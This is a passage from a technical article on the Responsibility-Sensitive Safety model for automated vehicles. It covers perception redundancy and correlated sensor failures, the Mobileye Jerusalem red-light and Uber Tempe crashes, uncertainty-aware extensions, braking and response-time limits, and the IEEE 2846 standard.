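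P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

The value of c is 1 if the failures are independent, and 2 if the two fail together twice as often as chance would predict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this condition "one side c-approximate independent" because it limits only how much *more* often than chance the two fail together.

The proof is short. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two subsystems are wrong. There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails together with probability at most cp². The vote therefore produces a miss with probability at most 3cp² and a ghost with probability at most 3cp², so:

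P(safety-critical error) ≤ 6cp²

If c is 1, a total of one in a billion requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss and one ghost per 77,000 hours in each subsystem. The claim that about 100,000 hours of data are enough comes from this calculation. To be 95% sure that a subsystem meets this rate, engineers need about 230,000 error-free hours, which is still thousands of times less than a billion. They can also record the data once and replay it after every major change to the sensing software, which isn't possible for planning because other drivers react to what the vehicle does.

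Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support the independence assumption with examples. Radar works in bad weather, which affects cameras, but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, which mostly don't affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog whereas lidar tends to report ghosts. Because the theorem treats misses and ghosts separately, they think approximate independence is still likely to hold. They add that a lidar impaired by fog would make the vehicle drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

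Later statements use two subsystems. In Intel's *If You Can Drive in Jerusalem, You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere* (2018), Shashua calls the approach "true redundancy" and lowers the data requirement to about 30,000 hours, roughly the square root of a billion. One subsystem uses only cameras and the other uses radar and lidar, and each should be able to drive the car alone. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), Weast makes a similar calculation for Intel, taking a human driver's risk of an injury crash to be 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Two independent subsystems, each only as good as the human driver, would fail together with a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, making the pair 50,000 times better than the human.

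But two subsystems can't produce a majority when they disagree. If the vehicle brakes whenever either one reports danger, it misses a danger only when both do, so the probability of a miss is p². But it also brakes for every ghost from either subsystem, so the probability of a ghost is about 2p. If it brakes only when both report danger, the probability of a ghost is p² and the probability of a miss is about 2p. With p at one in 30,000 hours, either rule leaves one kind of error occurring about once in 15,000 hours. Weast accepts this rate for ghosts, arguing that they only make the ride uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep safe distances, but many drivers don't. The smaller data requirement therefore supports a weaker guarantee than the theorem, which covers ghosts as well.

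### When subsystems fail together

The result depends heavily on c. If each subsystem has one miss and one ghost per 100,000 hours, the theorem guarantees at most one error in a billion hours only if c is below 1.7. This means two subsystems can fail together at most 1.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Shared conditions can easily break this limit. Suppose that heavy rain or a low sun affects 1% of driving hours, and that both subsystems make all their misses in those hours. Each still misses one danger per 100,000 hours on average, but one per 1,000 in the bad hours. Even if the two err independently within the bad hours, they both miss in one bad hour out of a million, which is one hour in 100 million overall. If their misses were independent across all driving hours, the figure would be one in 10 billion. So c is 100, although neither subsystem's failure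 affects the other's.

A direct common cause is worse. If two neural networks learned from the same mislabelled images, they may make the same mistake at the same moment. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a simple formula for two subsystems whose failures have correlation ρ (here a correlation, not the response time):

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

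When p is tiny, p² is far smaller still, so even a weak correlation dominates the result. For two subsystems that each miss one danger per 100,000 hours:

| How the misses are related | Both miss about once in |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10 billion hours |
| Independent, but all within the same 1% of hours | 100 million hours |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 10 million hours |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 170,000 hours |

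The last row uses a correlation of the size Gottschalk and colleagues measured. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for objects. Using different network designs and starting values had almost no effect. A special training method could reduce the correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse.

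These experiments are weak evidence of the actual correlation in a car. The networks were simple, they got between 9% and 34% of the images wrong, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two networks given the same picture. In another experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues gave the networks views of a three-dimensional digit from different directions, as a simplified model of different sensors. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to get the full saving in test data. They conclude only that nobody can assume independence.

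The statistical argument also applies to real sensors. To get the full reduction in test data, engineers must show that the correlation c is about as small as p. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, even if the true correlation is zero, because only joint failures can reveal a correlation, and they are as rare as failures of the whole system. So 100,000 hours of data can support the figure for p, but for c Mobileye has to rely on engineering arguments such as the one about radar and metal objects. Those arguments are reasonable, but they would have to rule out shared causes of failure down to a level that no feasible test can check.

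### The red light in Jerusalem

An extra source of information can also make things worse, as it did for a Mobileye test car in May 2018. Shashua's article on true redundancy had just introduced the company's Jerusalem test fleet, whose cars drove with an RSS layer, twelve cameras and no radar or lidar. That same week, a car carrying a television crew from Israel's Channel 10 drove through a red light, according to Bloomberg's *Why Intel’s Mobileye Blew a Red Light While Showing Off Its Ride* (2018). Nobody was hurt. The crew's video appears to show the safety driver watching the car and letting it continue.

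Shashua told Bloomberg that the car's camera had correctly identified the light as red. But the traffic light also carried a transponder that sent its status to the car by radio, and the crew's wireless cameras interfered with the signal. The car followed the transponder instead of its camera. Image Sensors World's *Mobileye Autonomous Car Fails in Demo* (2018) quotes an EE Times report that Mobileye had fitted the transponder "for extra safety". Bachner (2018), in *Mobileye autonomous vehicle runs red light in Jerusalem*, gives the same explanation, also from the company. No independent investigation seems to have checked it.

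If Shashua's account is right, the car's two sources of information about the light disagreed, and the software used the wrong one. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a vote among three subsystems, and the car had only two sources. A rule that stops the car if either source indicates red would have prevented the error, but it would also cause some needless stops at green lights.

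The RSS layer probably had no reason to intervene. The RSS rules for junctions depend on who has priority, which the signal determines at a traffic light. If the car wrongly perceives a green light and no crossing car is close by, driving on complies with those rules. Shashua said that Mobileye had corrected the mistake and was improving the shielding of the car's computers. Two weeks later, *Israel Warns Mobileye its Drivers Are on the Hook for Violations* (Hadar, 2018) cited an unnamed person at Israel's transport ministry, who said the ministry had told Mobileye that its test drivers might be personally liable for such violations.

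### Which errors count

Weast thinks critics of automated vehicles worry about too many errors. Missing an object 50 m off the side of the road wouldn't change how the vehicle drives, and missing a car in one frame out of 60 matters little. On this view, a sensing failure should count only if it stops the vehicle from making a proper response when the situation requires one. RSS makes this idea precise by defining when a response is necessary.

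Oboril and colleagues turn it into a test for cars following one another. A miss is relevant to safety if:

perceived distance > RSS safe distance > true distance

A vehicle that overestimates the distance to another car may treat an unsafe gap as safe. An undetected car counts as infinitely far away. In the base example, registering a 42.4 m gap as 44.5 m is just about enough to cause this mistake. Registering a 100 m gap as 105 m does not cause it, because 100 m is already safe.

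To estimate how often such errors would cause crashes, Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of severe perception errors by the share of time in which an error could do harm, for example because the car ahead is slowing down. In drone recordings of German motorways, that share was about a fifth. To keep crashes to one per million hours, the vehicle may therefore make at most one severe perception error per 200,000 hours. Counting only severe errors loosens the requirement on perception a lot, but accounting for the traffic situation loosens it only by another factor of five.

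The method was also tested on real sensor data. A lidar-based detector from academic research, run on 1.4 hours of recorded driving, had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each of those frames as an error gives about 12 errors per hour. At that rate, the model predicts a crash roughly every 25 minutes, compared with one severe accident per 130,000 hours for human drivers on German motorways. Nobody would use this detector to drive a car, since it finds only about 90% of objects and relies on one sensor. The calculation also assumed that every missed car was standing still and that the vehicle was driving at the speed limit. Still, the figures show how far an ordinary research detector is from the required error rate, which it exceeds by a factor of over two million.

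Engineers can use Weast's definition to decide which errors to count once they have found them, but not to predict errors that nobody has seen. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) report that engineers can't fully specify what a perception system must recognise, so they can't fully verify the system, and any test of it is incomplete. For example, a specification can require the vehicle to detect pedestrians, but nobody can list every way a pedestrian may look. One might wear a costume or carry a mattress.

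Gottschalk and colleagues also object to leaving out situations that look harmless to people. Cars on autopilot have had fatal accidents in such situations, so a tester who discards the "irrelevant" frames may discard ones that matter. This objection applies to anyone who uses Weast's criterion to decide in advance which scenes to label and test. It doesn't refute Weast, because the criterion depends on the true distance and not on how a scene looks to a person. The statistical problem also remains, because roads change and a hundred thousand recorded hours support an error rate only for roads, weather and objects like those in the recordings.

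### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car is not known to have used RSS, so the crash isn't a failure of RSS. It does show in unusual detail what perception errors can do to any planner, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the background, and its timeline runs as follows:

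- **5.6 seconds before impact:** Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. The car was doing 44 mph (71 km/h).
- **5.2 seconds:** Lidar detected an unknown object, which the software treated as stationary.
- **4.2 to 2.7 seconds:** The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object.
- **2.6 seconds:** The software classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane.
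- **1.5 seconds:** She became an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around her.
- **1.2 seconds:** She became a bicycle in the car's path. Steering around her was no longer possible.
- **0.2 seconds:** The car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. It hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

The sensors detected Herzberg, and the system reported no sensor fault. According to the NTSB, the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object, so it couldn't determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

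She was about 107 m away when first detected, and a car at that speed needs about 57 m to stop with the response time and braking from the base example. But an RSS layer that received the same data would probably have let the car continue. For most of those five seconds, the software represented her as either a stationary object beside the car's path or a vehicle in the next lane, and the sideways gap was large enough in both cases. RSS would have needed data showing her actual movement across the road to call for braking.

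When an object's classification is unstable, Weast suggests using limits that are cautious enough for anything the object might be. Here that would have meant allowing for a pedestrian who might step into the lane. This would probably have helped, but only if the engineers had accepted that pedestrians cross at such places. Three independent sensing subsystems wouldn't have corrected that omission, because if each were built on the assumption that nobody crosses there, all three would classify the situation as safe.

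The omitted situation was foreseeable. The NTSB found that Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Uber's test drivers reported that they sometimes met pedestrians crossing away from junctions. The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence that unknown conditions can't be bounded, and stronger evidence that developers can leave out known ones.

A precaution against false alarms also played a part. When only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software was designed to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car wouldn't brake hard just to reduce the impact. The operator was the main safeguard, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five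 of the last six seconds before the crash.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps the tracking history and brakes as hard as it is allowed to even when it can't avoid a crash. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The claim is believable, but it was easier to make once everyone knew which case the software had to handle.

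### Building uncertainty into the rules

RSS can take perceptual uncertainty into account. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats perception as a form of measurement, with an uncertainty for which engineers can set safety requirements. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki, Weast and colleagues, 2020), short for Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety, applies this approach to RSS.

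Ordinary RSS works with a single best estimate of the road. PURSS instead uses a set of credible states that contains the true one with a chosen level of confidence, and the vehicle must act safely in all of them. If the gap could be anything from 42 to 47 m, the vehicle checks that it would be safe at 42 m. If an object could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, it prepares for whichever requires more caution. In the Tempe crash, the set could have included a pedestrian walking into the lane, even while another classification seemed more likely.

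Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, start from an acceptable risk instead. They enlarge the RSS distance until the probability that the true safe distance exceeds it falls below a threshold. The extra distance depends on the threshold and the error distribution. Suppose the measured gap in the base example has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 m. To limit the risk of a true gap below 44.5 m to one in a thousand, the vehicle needs a measured gap of 47.6 m, and to limit it to one in a billion, it needs 50.5 m.

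A margin of just three metres can make the risk a million times lower, but only if the errors stay normally distributed far beyond anything engineers have observed. A sensor that confuses one car with another may be wrong by 20 m. A margin also doesn't help with an object the sensors have missed completely, since there is no measurement to add it to.

These methods also need a way to detect when the perception system's output is uncertain. Hasuo mentions two possible signals: neural networks' confidence scores and disagreement between sensors. But confidence scores can mislead. In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, the errors of two networks overlapped most on the images where the networks' confidence was highest. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal an error when both are wrong in the same way. In *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*,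 Li, Wu and colleagues propose a version of RSS that adjusts its settings to the perceptual risk and the situation, because fixed settings can make a vehicle unsafe or inefficient.

A perception contract sets limits on the perception system's errors, and the planner must be safe for every error within those limits. For the base example, the contract might require that the measured gap is never more than 5% too large and that detection takes at most a tenth of a second longer than planned. The vehicle would then need a measured gap of about 51 m instead of 44.5 m for the proof about the car ahead to hold again. Safety would then depend on how often the perception system's errors exceed the limits.

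In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) describe how to argue for such a bound. They start with dangerous scenarios, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and identify the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in each, which they call hazardous misperception patterns. For example, missing an oncoming car in one frame may be harmless, but missing it in a third of the frames may cause a crash. They then set limits on how often the scenario occurs, how often the pattern occurs in it, and how often the two together end in a crash. Engineers can measure the error rates separately for conditions that affect perception, such as rain, and combine them into an overall limit.

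This approach replaces the broad assumption of correct perception with many smaller, testable claims. It would also expose shared bad conditions, which an average error rate hides. One of the claims, however, is that the list covers every hazardous misperception in the scenario. Unknown objects and conditions could make this claim false, and tests can't establish it the way they can establish an error rate.

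There is little recent evidence. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) examines how a driving agent changes its behaviour when told how uncertain its perception is, a question the paper describes as unaddressed by earlier work. Checking the one-in-a-billion claim requires each subsystem's rate of safety-critical misses and ghosts, and how often two subsystems fail together. No developer seems to have published these figures for a production vehicle in 2025 or 2026, so outsiders cannot check p or c.

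## When braking or movement exceeds the assumed limits

A vehicle with perfect perception still can't be sure what the car ahead will do next or how well its own tyres will grip when it brakes. RSS assumes limits for both, based on the worst reasonable behaviour rather than the worst possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the no-collision proof no longer applies if the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit B.

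Hasuo gives the example of a comet strike. None of the five RSS rules mentions comets, but the proof for two cars in one lane excludes them because the automated vehicle wouldn't be responsible for the resulting crash. RSS excludes reckless cut-ins and excessive braking by the car in front for the same reason. But hard braking, unlike a comet strike, happens every day, so the braking limit assumed for the car in front, B, determines how much ordinary traffic the proof covers.

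### A leader that brakes too hard

In the base example, both cars travel at 25 m/s, and the 44.5 m gap between them is calculated for a leader that brakes at 0.8 g at most. A leader that brakes at 1.0 g stops in 31.9 m instead of 39.8 m, so the gap is 8.0 m too short if the ego vehicle makes the weakest response the rules permit. In that case, it hits the stationary leader at about 32 km/h.

| Leader's actual braking | Impact speed | Gap that would have been enough |
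|---|---|---|
| 0.8 g (the assumed limit) | No collision | 44.5 m |
| 1.0 g | 32 km/h | 52.4 m |
| 1.5 g | 49 km/h | 63.1 m |
| Stops at once | 71 km/h | 84.3 m |

The case in the last row could happen. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a lead vehicle hitting a large boulder that has just fallen onto the road.

A real vehicle would often do better than this. The formula lets the ego vehicle speed up during its response time, which few vehicles would do so close to another car. If it holds a steady 25 m/s and then brakes at 0.5 g, it stops about 12 cm behind the leader that braked at 1.0 g. Braking harder helps more. Even after speeding up, the ego vehicle needs only 0.57 g to avoid the leader that brakes at 1.0 g, and 0.68 g if the leader brakes at 1.5 g. Avoiding a leader that stops at once would take 1.13 g, which is more than most cars can manage. So a good vehicle will probably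 avoid a crash if the leader moderately exceeds the limit, but the proof guarantees only the weakest permitted response.

The maximum braking of a lead vehicle is uncertain. Koopman and colleagues write that manufacturers don't design most vehicles to brake above 1 g, but they doubt that this holds for every car on public roads. Owners fit stronger brakes and grippier tyres, and the strength of the driver's leg also affects braking. Friction doesn't limit braking to 1 g either, because some materials grip well enough to exceed it, so a rigorous proof would have to restrict which tyres people may fit.

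*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposes a driver-assistance system based on RSS and mentions in passing that some automatic emergency braking systems brake at 1.5 g. That seems high compared with what Koopman and colleagues report. If it's right, some of the hardest-braking leaders are cars with modern safety equipment, and a B of 0.8 g is far too low for them. The guarantee in *Vision Zero* again depends on the leader braking no harder than B.

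### The ego vehicle's own brakes

The ego vehicle must also be able to brake at b or harder. If its brakes deliver 0.4 g instead of 0.5 g in the base example, it hits the leader at about 43 km/h, even though the leader kept to its limit. A 20% shortfall in the ego vehicle's braking therefore does more harm than a 25% excess in the leader's. The ego vehicle is also at fault in the model, because failing to reach b breaks its proper response, whereas a leader that exceeds B has broken its own.

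Koopman and colleagues set out the physics that limits b. On a level road, a car can brake at μg at most, where μ is now the coefficient of friction between tyre and road (and not the sideways margin of the lateral formula). On a descent at angle θ, the most it can achieve is:

g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

On a downhill slope, a car brakes less strongly because gravity pulls it forward and its tyres press less firmly on the road. If the tyres can deliver at most 0.5 g on the level, a 10% descent leaves about 0.4 g. If the car ahead can brake at 0.8 g on the level, its braking falls to about 0.7 g, a smaller proportional loss. The safe distance therefore rises from 44.5 m to about 57 m.

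Bends also use up grip. If the tyres grip equally well in every direction, the braking that remains on a bend of radius r is:

√((μg)² − (v²/r)²)

At 25 m/s on a bend with a radius of 200 m, turning uses 0.32 g of grip. A car with 0.5 g of total grip can then brake at only 0.39 g, although it can brake harder as it slows down.

The state of the car also affects how well it can brake. Koopman and colleagues list brakes that fade as they overheat, brakes wet from a puddle, cold or worn tyres, damaged actuators, and interactions between the brakes and the stability control.

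Brakes also need time to build up force, while the original formula assumes full braking from the first instant. *Vision Zero* extends the definition of safe distance to any *braking profile*, a description of how the car's speed falls over time. The purpose is to let its driver-assistance system brake earlier and more smoothly, since sudden strong braking without warning might itself be dangerous. The same method can account for brakes that build up force slowly. If the ego vehicle's deceleration grows by 10 m/s² every second, it reaches 0.5 g after about half a second, and the vehicle travels 6.4 m farther than the original formula allows. Using this profile in the calculation repairs the proof, provided that the real brakes always do at least as well as the profile.

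A road surface that changes during the stop is harder to allow for. In an example from Koopman and colleagues, the leader brakes in snowy weather on tracks that other cars have cleared, while the ego vehicle is slightly to one side and its tyres end up on ice. If this happens in the base example two seconds after the ego vehicle starts to brake, and the ice limits its braking to 0.1 g, it hits the leader at about 54 km/h, even though it began with a safe gap and had braked correctly until then. The outcome depends on the narrow strips of road under each car's tyres, whereas a weather service may know only the average condition of a kilometre of road.

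### A separate proof for each kind of road

Developers could choose limits wide enough for every road and all weather, but vehicles would then need very long following distances. Koopman and colleagues tabulate safe distances for the same speed, response time and acceleration as the base example. In their table, an ego vehicle on ice behind a leader on a good road needs more than half a kilometre. This figure is slightly pessimistic because it assumes that the ego vehicle accelerates at 0.3 g on a surface where it can barely brake. Without that acceleration, the distance would still be well over 400 m.

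The ice accounts for only part of this distance. The following values come from the RSS formula, again with both cars at 25 m/s:

| Conditions | Weakest ego braking | Strongest leader braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, ego brakes known to be good | 0.7 g | 0.8 g | 24 m |
| Base example | 0.5 g | 0.8 g | 44.5 m |
| Both cars on ice | 0.1 g | 0.2 g | 211 m |
| Ego on ice, leader possibly on dry road | 0.1 g | 0.8 g | 330 m |

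If both cars could brake at exactly 0.1 g, a 51 m gap would be enough, only slightly more than in the base example. Most of the 330 m is needed because the leader might have much better grip than the ego vehicle.

Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain (the conditions the vehicle is designed to drive in) into many small regions called μODDs, each with its own narrow limits and proof. One might cover flat, dry, divided highways at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover any hill with patches of ice. The vehicle's software estimates the current conditions and applies the limits of the matching region. If no normal region matches, the software switches to a defensive region, which usually means bringing the vehicle to a stop. Developers could start with a few very cautious regions, such as ones limited to speeds below 20 km/h, and add more permissive ones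 later.

The proof still holds within a region, but the software may select the wrong region. Koopman and colleagues handle this with probabilities. If temperatures are freezing after recent rain, the software should select a region that allows for ice, even if nobody has seen any. The vehicle should also slow down before a bridge, because bridges freeze before the road does. The researchers concede that this approach may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it separates what engineers can prove from what they can only estimate.

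That separation is useful because engineers can test each region's worst case on a track and, after a crash, check whether the conditions were outside the limits. But the guarantee for a whole journey now depends on choosing the right region, and friction is difficult to measure without braking hard. Koopman and colleagues suggest that vehicles brake occasionally to test the grip, but this measures it only at that spot. They leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

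Switching also creates a problem for the induction, which has to start from a safe gap. A vehicle following at 44.5 m on a dry road is far too close when it enters the icy region in the table, where it needs 211 m. A gap of 44.5 m is enough there only if both cars have already slowed to about 35 km/h. The vehicle therefore has to predict the ice early enough to slow down or drop back, and neither region's proof covers that prediction.

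### A response time that varies

The response time ρ is another limit the ego vehicle has to meet. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Robin Dehler and colleagues at Ulm University study a vehicle that hands its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a wireless network. Offloading saves computing power and energy on board, but the data takes time to travel.

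The delay was measured in 500 simulation runs by making an object appear in front of a simulated vehicle and timing its reaction. The 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of the measurements exceed, was 0.319 seconds with planning on board and 0.450 seconds with planning on the server. In the base example, these response times require gaps of 36.9 m and 42.4 m, so planning on the server adds 5.5 m to the required gap.

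The vehicle may use the server while the gap is safe for the longer response time. If the gap becomes too short for that, but still leaves time to switch back to the on-board planner and respond, the situation is "guarded" and the vehicle prepares to switch. If the gap shrinks further, the vehicle switches back and makes its proper response.

The proof requires a response time that the vehicle never exceeds, and a 99th percentile doesn't provide one. Dehler and colleagues acknowledge that a system planning ten times a second will exceed the 99th percentile about once every ten seconds on average. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows 0.1 seconds later and will very likely be on time. But in the base example, an extra 0.1 seconds uses up 4.3 m and leads to a collision at about 23 km/h if the ego vehicle responds as weakly as the rules allow.

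Late cycles would rarely coincide with such an emergency if they occurred at random, but Dehler and colleagues point out that dense traffic increases delays, and a poor network connection can easily last longer than one cycle. They also use the average time needed to switch back, 54 milliseconds, and some switches must take longer.

They also made eight test drives on real roads, with a second car provoking dangerous situations. Seven times the situation became guarded and then safe again, so the vehicle could keep using the server. It became dangerous ten times, four of them straight from safe, which left no time to prepare the switch. The drives show that the method runs in a real car, but they are far too few to show how often its response would come too late.

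### How far a pedestrian can move

RSS applies the same method to pedestrians, with different limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that someone standing on a residential street accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in any direction for 0.5 seconds and then slows down at 2 m/s². The person covers at most 25 cm while speeding up and another 25 cm while stopping, so the vehicle must be able to stay at least 50 cm away.

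When the limits for speeding up and slowing down have the same value a, the distance is aρ². Doubling the time therefore quadruples the distance, so a person who accelerates for a full second instead of half a second needs 2 m instead of 50 cm. A car whose path passes 1 m from the person satisfies the 50 cm rule, but a person who accelerates for the full second could still reach that path.

The acceleration limit is fairly realistic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt, and even he would need only about 1 m under the half-second rule. The time limit is more doubtful, because it assumes the person notices the car and begins to stop within half a second. Suppose someone looking at a phone steps out, reaches 1 m/s and keeps walking. With the response time and braking from the base example, a car travelling at 30 km/h takes 2.5 seconds to stop,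 and the person walks 2.25 m in that time.

In another example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a person running along a residential road at 10 km/h. Using the same limits as before, they say that cars should not enter the runner's path less than 15 m ahead. Those limits give a stopping distance of about 5 m, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The longer distance is safer, but a regulator couldn't tell from this example which limits to adopt.

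On faster roads with a sidewalk, the vehicle has priority and may assume that pedestrians stay on the sidewalk, so their assumed movement into the road is effectively zero. With the base example's values, a car at 50 km/h needs about 31 m to stop. If someone steps out closer than that and the car can't avoid them, the car isn't responsible under the model. Human drivers make the same assumption, but the assumption excludes a familiar kind of fatal accident from the guarantee.

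### Fitting the limits to recorded traffic

Developers could base the limits on observed behavior. In *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried this with almost three hours of drone recordings of 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users on a university campus in Aachen, Germany. For each type of road user in each of four traffic scenarios, they set the limit at the largest recorded value.

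In the scenario where the ego vehicle drives alongside a pedestrian or another vehicle, the highest sideways speed was 0.22 m/s for pedestrians and 0.31 m/s for vehicles. The highest sideways acceleration among the vehicles was 1.18 m/s², about six times the illustrative value used earlier to calculate the sideways safe distance. With the higher value, a neighbouring car that starts with no sideways speed needs 37 cm of room instead of 3 cm.

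The result for cyclists shows a weakness in the method. None of the 73 cases included sideways movement towards the ego vehicle, so the limit came out as 0.0 m/s. A vehicle using this limit would assume that cyclists never swerve towards it. The scenario also includes only road users whose paths are not expected to cross the ego vehicle's, and Certad and colleagues analyse crossing pedestrians separately. A real vehicle can't make this distinction, because someone about to step off the sidewalk looks like someone who will stay on it.

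Later cases can also exceed any limit based on a recorded maximum. If the cases are independent and traffic doesn't change, the chance that the next one exceeds the maximum of n earlier cases is up to 1 in n + 1. For the 4,416 cases of pedestrians alongside the vehicle, that is about 1 in 4,400, and a fleet in a busy city could encounter that many pedestrians in a morning.

*SafeCast* (2025) describes a system for predicting how road users will move. The system estimates the RSS limits from each road user's recent movements, instead of using fixed values, to account for rain, vehicle type and driving style and to avoid needless caution. This may well improve predictions, but it is a poor way to choose B because a driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds can still brake hard in an emergency.

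*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) checked German and Chinese traffic recordings against a safe-distance rule similar to the one in RSS, with a reaction time of 1 second. The German drivers were too close about 8% of the time. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. The counts depend heavily on the values chosen for the rule, and the paper found many more violations than an earlier study because it included the reaction time.

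From findings like these, Wolf (2024) argues in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* that worst-case assumptions make automated vehicles perform worse than they need to. Wolf is right that human driving often counts as unsafe by formal standards yet leads to few accidents, but this doesn't show that the shorter gaps are safe in an emergency. Drivers who follow too closely usually avoid a crash because the car ahead seldom brakes at its limit. To choose B, regulators need to know how often lead vehicles brake harder than 0.8 g, which can't be learned from following distances.

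### What caution costs in traffic

Assuming wider limits makes the proof apply more often but forces cars to drive farther apart. In the extreme case described by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, B, the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead, is infinite. The ego vehicle must then treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow normally.

Allowing for harder braking by the leader reduces a lane's capacity. Suppose every car is 5 m long, drives at 25 m/s and keeps exactly the RSS distance. With the base example's limits, one lane carries about 1,820 cars an hour. Raising B to 1.0 g reduces this by around 14%, to 1,570, and raising it to 1.5 g reduces it to 1,320. If the leader might stop instantly, the figure is about 1,010.

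Traffic engineers commonly put the capacity of a motorway lane at about 2,400 vehicles an hour, reached at around 85 km/h. The average gap at that flow is about 30 m, but RSS would require 41 m under the base example's limits. Human drivers achieve this capacity partly by following more closely than RSS allows.

Automated vehicles could be designed to brake harder, which would shorten the safe distance. If b is 0.7 g and B stays at 0.8 g, that distance falls to 24 m and the lane could carry about 3,100 cars an hour. But the vehicle must then brake at 0.7 g or more whenever the distance is still too short after its response time. Braking this hard is uncomfortable and increases the risk that a human driver behind will hit the vehicle. The higher requirement also makes the proof more likely to fail on a wet road, where the tyres may not deliver 0.7 g.

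The response time and the braking limits can offset each other. Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for the ego vehicle's acceleration, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. At 25 m/s, these values give a safe distance of 50 m. This is longer than in the base example, despite the quicker response, because the ego vehicle brakes more gently.

### IEEE 2846 and the role of regulators

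The main standard on such assumptions is IEEE 2846, from an international association of engineers. It applies to any mathematical model of safe driving, including RSS. According to an overview of the final draft (IEEE, 2022), the standard covers a set of common traffic scenarios and lists, for each one, the aspects of other road users' movement for which a developer must consider a limit. For a car following another, this is the lead car's maximum braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, possibly against a red light, the list includes maximum speed, how quickly the person can change direction, and response time.

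The standard gives these limits as symbols and leaves the numbers to the developer. The numbers must reflect "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Read literally, this definition would make a braking limit of 0.8 g hard to justify, because braking at 1.0 g is possible and anyone with enough recordings could measure how often it happens. But the definition doesn't specify how rare an event has to be before a developer can ignore it. In a review of published measurements for the standard, the highest pedestrian speed was 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter in history. No vehicle could drive through a town if it assumed that everyone might run that fast.

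IEEE (2022) still lists the 2022 edition of the standard as active, together with an amendment, 2846a-2025, that adds lane changes and more types of road user. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) reported that the approved draft of the amendment was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. The working group's eight voting members then included Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, but neither Mobileye nor Intel. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, contains advice for developers on how to choose and check the values. According to IEEE's *WG* page for the working group, the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system.

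Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, because they amount to a list of what a driver, human or automated, may assume about everyone else. This is a strong argument, since how much traffic flow to give up for safety is a public decision, and a company that chose its own B could make its cars more agile by assuming that other people brake gently. In *Vision Zero* they add that data collected by cars on the road could help regulators set suitable rules for each place, such as a school zone.

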